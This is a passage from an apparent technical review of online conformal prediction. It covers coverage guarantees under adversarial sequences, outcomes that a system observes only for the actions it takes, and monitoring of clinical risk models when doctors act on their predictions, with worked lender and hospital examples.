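A system that listed every answer in nine rounds out of ten and no answer in the tenth would have exactly 90 per cent coverage and give no information. The bound can be tighter at settings that produce similar behaviour. Raising the step size γ from 0.005 to 1 tightens the bound after 10,000 rounds from 1.8 percentage points to 0.02, but a single miss then lowers the working level by 0.9. If the level was 0.1 before the miss, the next eight sets contain every answer. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can make the sets swing between too large and too small.

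Errors can also come in long runs. Suppose users bring 1,800 easy cases that the sets all cover. The working level climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the sets become very small. The users can then bring about 220 cases in a row that the sets miss before the level reaches 0, yet the average error over the whole period is only about 11 per cent. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves short-term behaviour with a method that adjusts to the size of the shift. The paper bounds the coverage error over shorter periods, provided coverage changes smoothly with the working level.

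All the errors could fall on one group, as with ordinary conformal prediction. An operator could keep a separate working level for each group, since the proof applies to any sequence, including one group's cases. But a group with 1,000 of the 10,000 cases would get only the looser limits that apply to 1,000 rounds.

Guaranteeing small sets as well as coverage is much harder. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies intervals between 0 and 1 and compares their length with that of the best single interval chosen in hindsight. Its algorithm starts with a narrow interval. After too many misses, it switches to an interval μ times as long as the shortest one that would have missed acceptably few points so far. An adversarial sequence can cause the permitted number of errors at each width before forcing the next increase. Starting from a width of 0.001 with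 μ = 5, the algorithm needs between four and five increases to reach the full range, so total errors can be several times the permitted number.

Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do much better on arbitrary sequences. On exchangeable data, another version of her algorithm almost meets the coverage target with intervals no longer than the best fixed one, apart from a minimum width. But no single algorithm can make the fewest possible errors in both settings, so an operator who guards against hostile users must accept extra errors even if the users turn out to be harmless.

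*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) treats prediction as a repeated game in which one player chooses the error level and an opponent chooses the outcome. The paper's strategy for the first player meets the coverage target in the long run against any opponent, and its guarantee on interval length improves when the opponent's behaviour is more restricted. This could suit users who adapt in limited ways, although the operator learns how limited they are only as the game goes on.

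### Outcomes that the system never sees

The update also needs the true answer in every round. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a month and waits a year for repayments would make 12,000 decisions before its first correction. It would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, study systems that observe an outcome only for the action they take. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mostly to patients with mild illness, whose recovery is easy to predict. Prediction intervals calibrated on those patients may be too narrow for a severely ill patient, yet a doctor deciding whether to give that patient the drug would rely on them. In one of the paper's simulations, where the probability of choosing an action could be as low as 0.1 per cent, prediction sets meant to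 cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered only about 42 per cent of those that the worst-affected action would have produced. The ordinary long-run bound still held for the outcomes the system observed.

Their remedy is to divide each observed error by the probability that the system would take that action. If the system chooses a drug 5 per cent of the time, each miss for that drug counts as 20 misses. On average, this gives the error rate the system would have seen if it had always chosen the drug. The method has three requirements:

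- The system must know the probability with which it chose each action.
- Every action must keep some minimum probability.
- No unrecorded factor may influence both the choice and the outcome.

The method allows users to respond in any way to earlier rounds. It is better suited to adaptation than reweighting inputs because it uses the probabilities of the system's own actions rather than the probabilities of users' inputs.

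In a simulation with a strong difference between actions, the method reduced the largest coverage error for any action from 25.2 percentage points to 1.7. When the researchers supplied badly wrong probabilities, the error was 25.2 points again. A second version, which also predicts how likely each set is to miss, kept the error to 3.0 points. On records from the online shop ZOZOTOWN, ordinary adaptive conformal prediction was already within about 2.5 points of the target coverage, and weighting made little difference.

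The lender could meet the second requirement by approving a random 5 per cent of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Before anyone adapted, this would add 20 loans and about 6 defaults per 1,000 applications, using more than a tenth of the lender's 5 per cent allowance. The random approvals would also provide little data. Qiao and colleagues show that the precision for a rare action depends on the number of rounds multiplied by the action's minimum probability, so 10,000 rounds at 5 per cent give about as much precision as 500 observations.

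### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

An organisation that doesn't correct its model automatically still needs to notice when the model deteriorates. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain why this is difficult in hospitals. A model may predict a patient's risk under standard care, but if doctors respond with extra treatment, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

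Suppose a model predicts a 40 per cent risk for 200 patients and a 5 per cent risk for another 800. Conditions have changed, and the true risk in the first group is now 60 per cent without treatment. Doctors treat 180 of those 200 patients and nobody else, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the events.

| Patients compared | Average predicted risk | Share with the event |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if doctors treated nobody | 12% | 16% |
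| All 1,000, as doctors treated them | 12% | 7.9% |
| The 820 untreated patients | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| The 20 untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% | 40% | 60% |

The hospital can't observe the first row. From the second, it would conclude that the model overestimates risk, when the model actually underestimates it. The error almost disappears in the third row because few untreated patients were at high risk, so only the last row shows the error's true size.

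Feng and colleagues therefore recommend *conditional* measures, which compare patients with the same prediction. One is the calibration curve, which gives the share of patients who have the event at each level of predicted risk. For a model that answers only yes or no, the equivalents are the share of its positive predictions and the share of its negative predictions that are correct. A hospital can validly test for changes in these measures using only untreated patients if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that, at each prediction, any difference in risk between untreated patients and patients in general stays constant over time. Under the second condition, the curve may be wrong, but changes in it still reflect real changes.

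These conditions could fail if doctors gradually learn which predictions to distrust and act on signs of illness that the hospital doesn't record. In the main simulations of Feng and colleagues, monitors also took longer to detect a problem the more closely doctors followed the model, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated. An alternative method weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated. With the most trusting doctors, this method never detected the problem, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities.

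They also simulated monitoring with real records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 but could not identify the cause. Possible causes included a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the effects of the virus itself.

Conditional measures would help the lender as well. After a hundred applicants cleared their cards with borrowed money, the default rate among all approved borrowers rose from 8.2 to 11.3 per cent. If all hundred scored just above the threshold, in a band that previously held 50 applicants with 6 defaults, the rate in that band would double from 12 to 24 per cent. The lender would still have to wait for repayments to see this.

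*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a monitoring team must first define the causal quantity it wants to track, because this quantity determines whether ordinary records are enough or the team has to intervene. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions affect outcomes, and applies them to monitoring. If a hospital judged it safe, it could run a simple test of this kind by hiding the predictions for a random tenth of its patients and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's.
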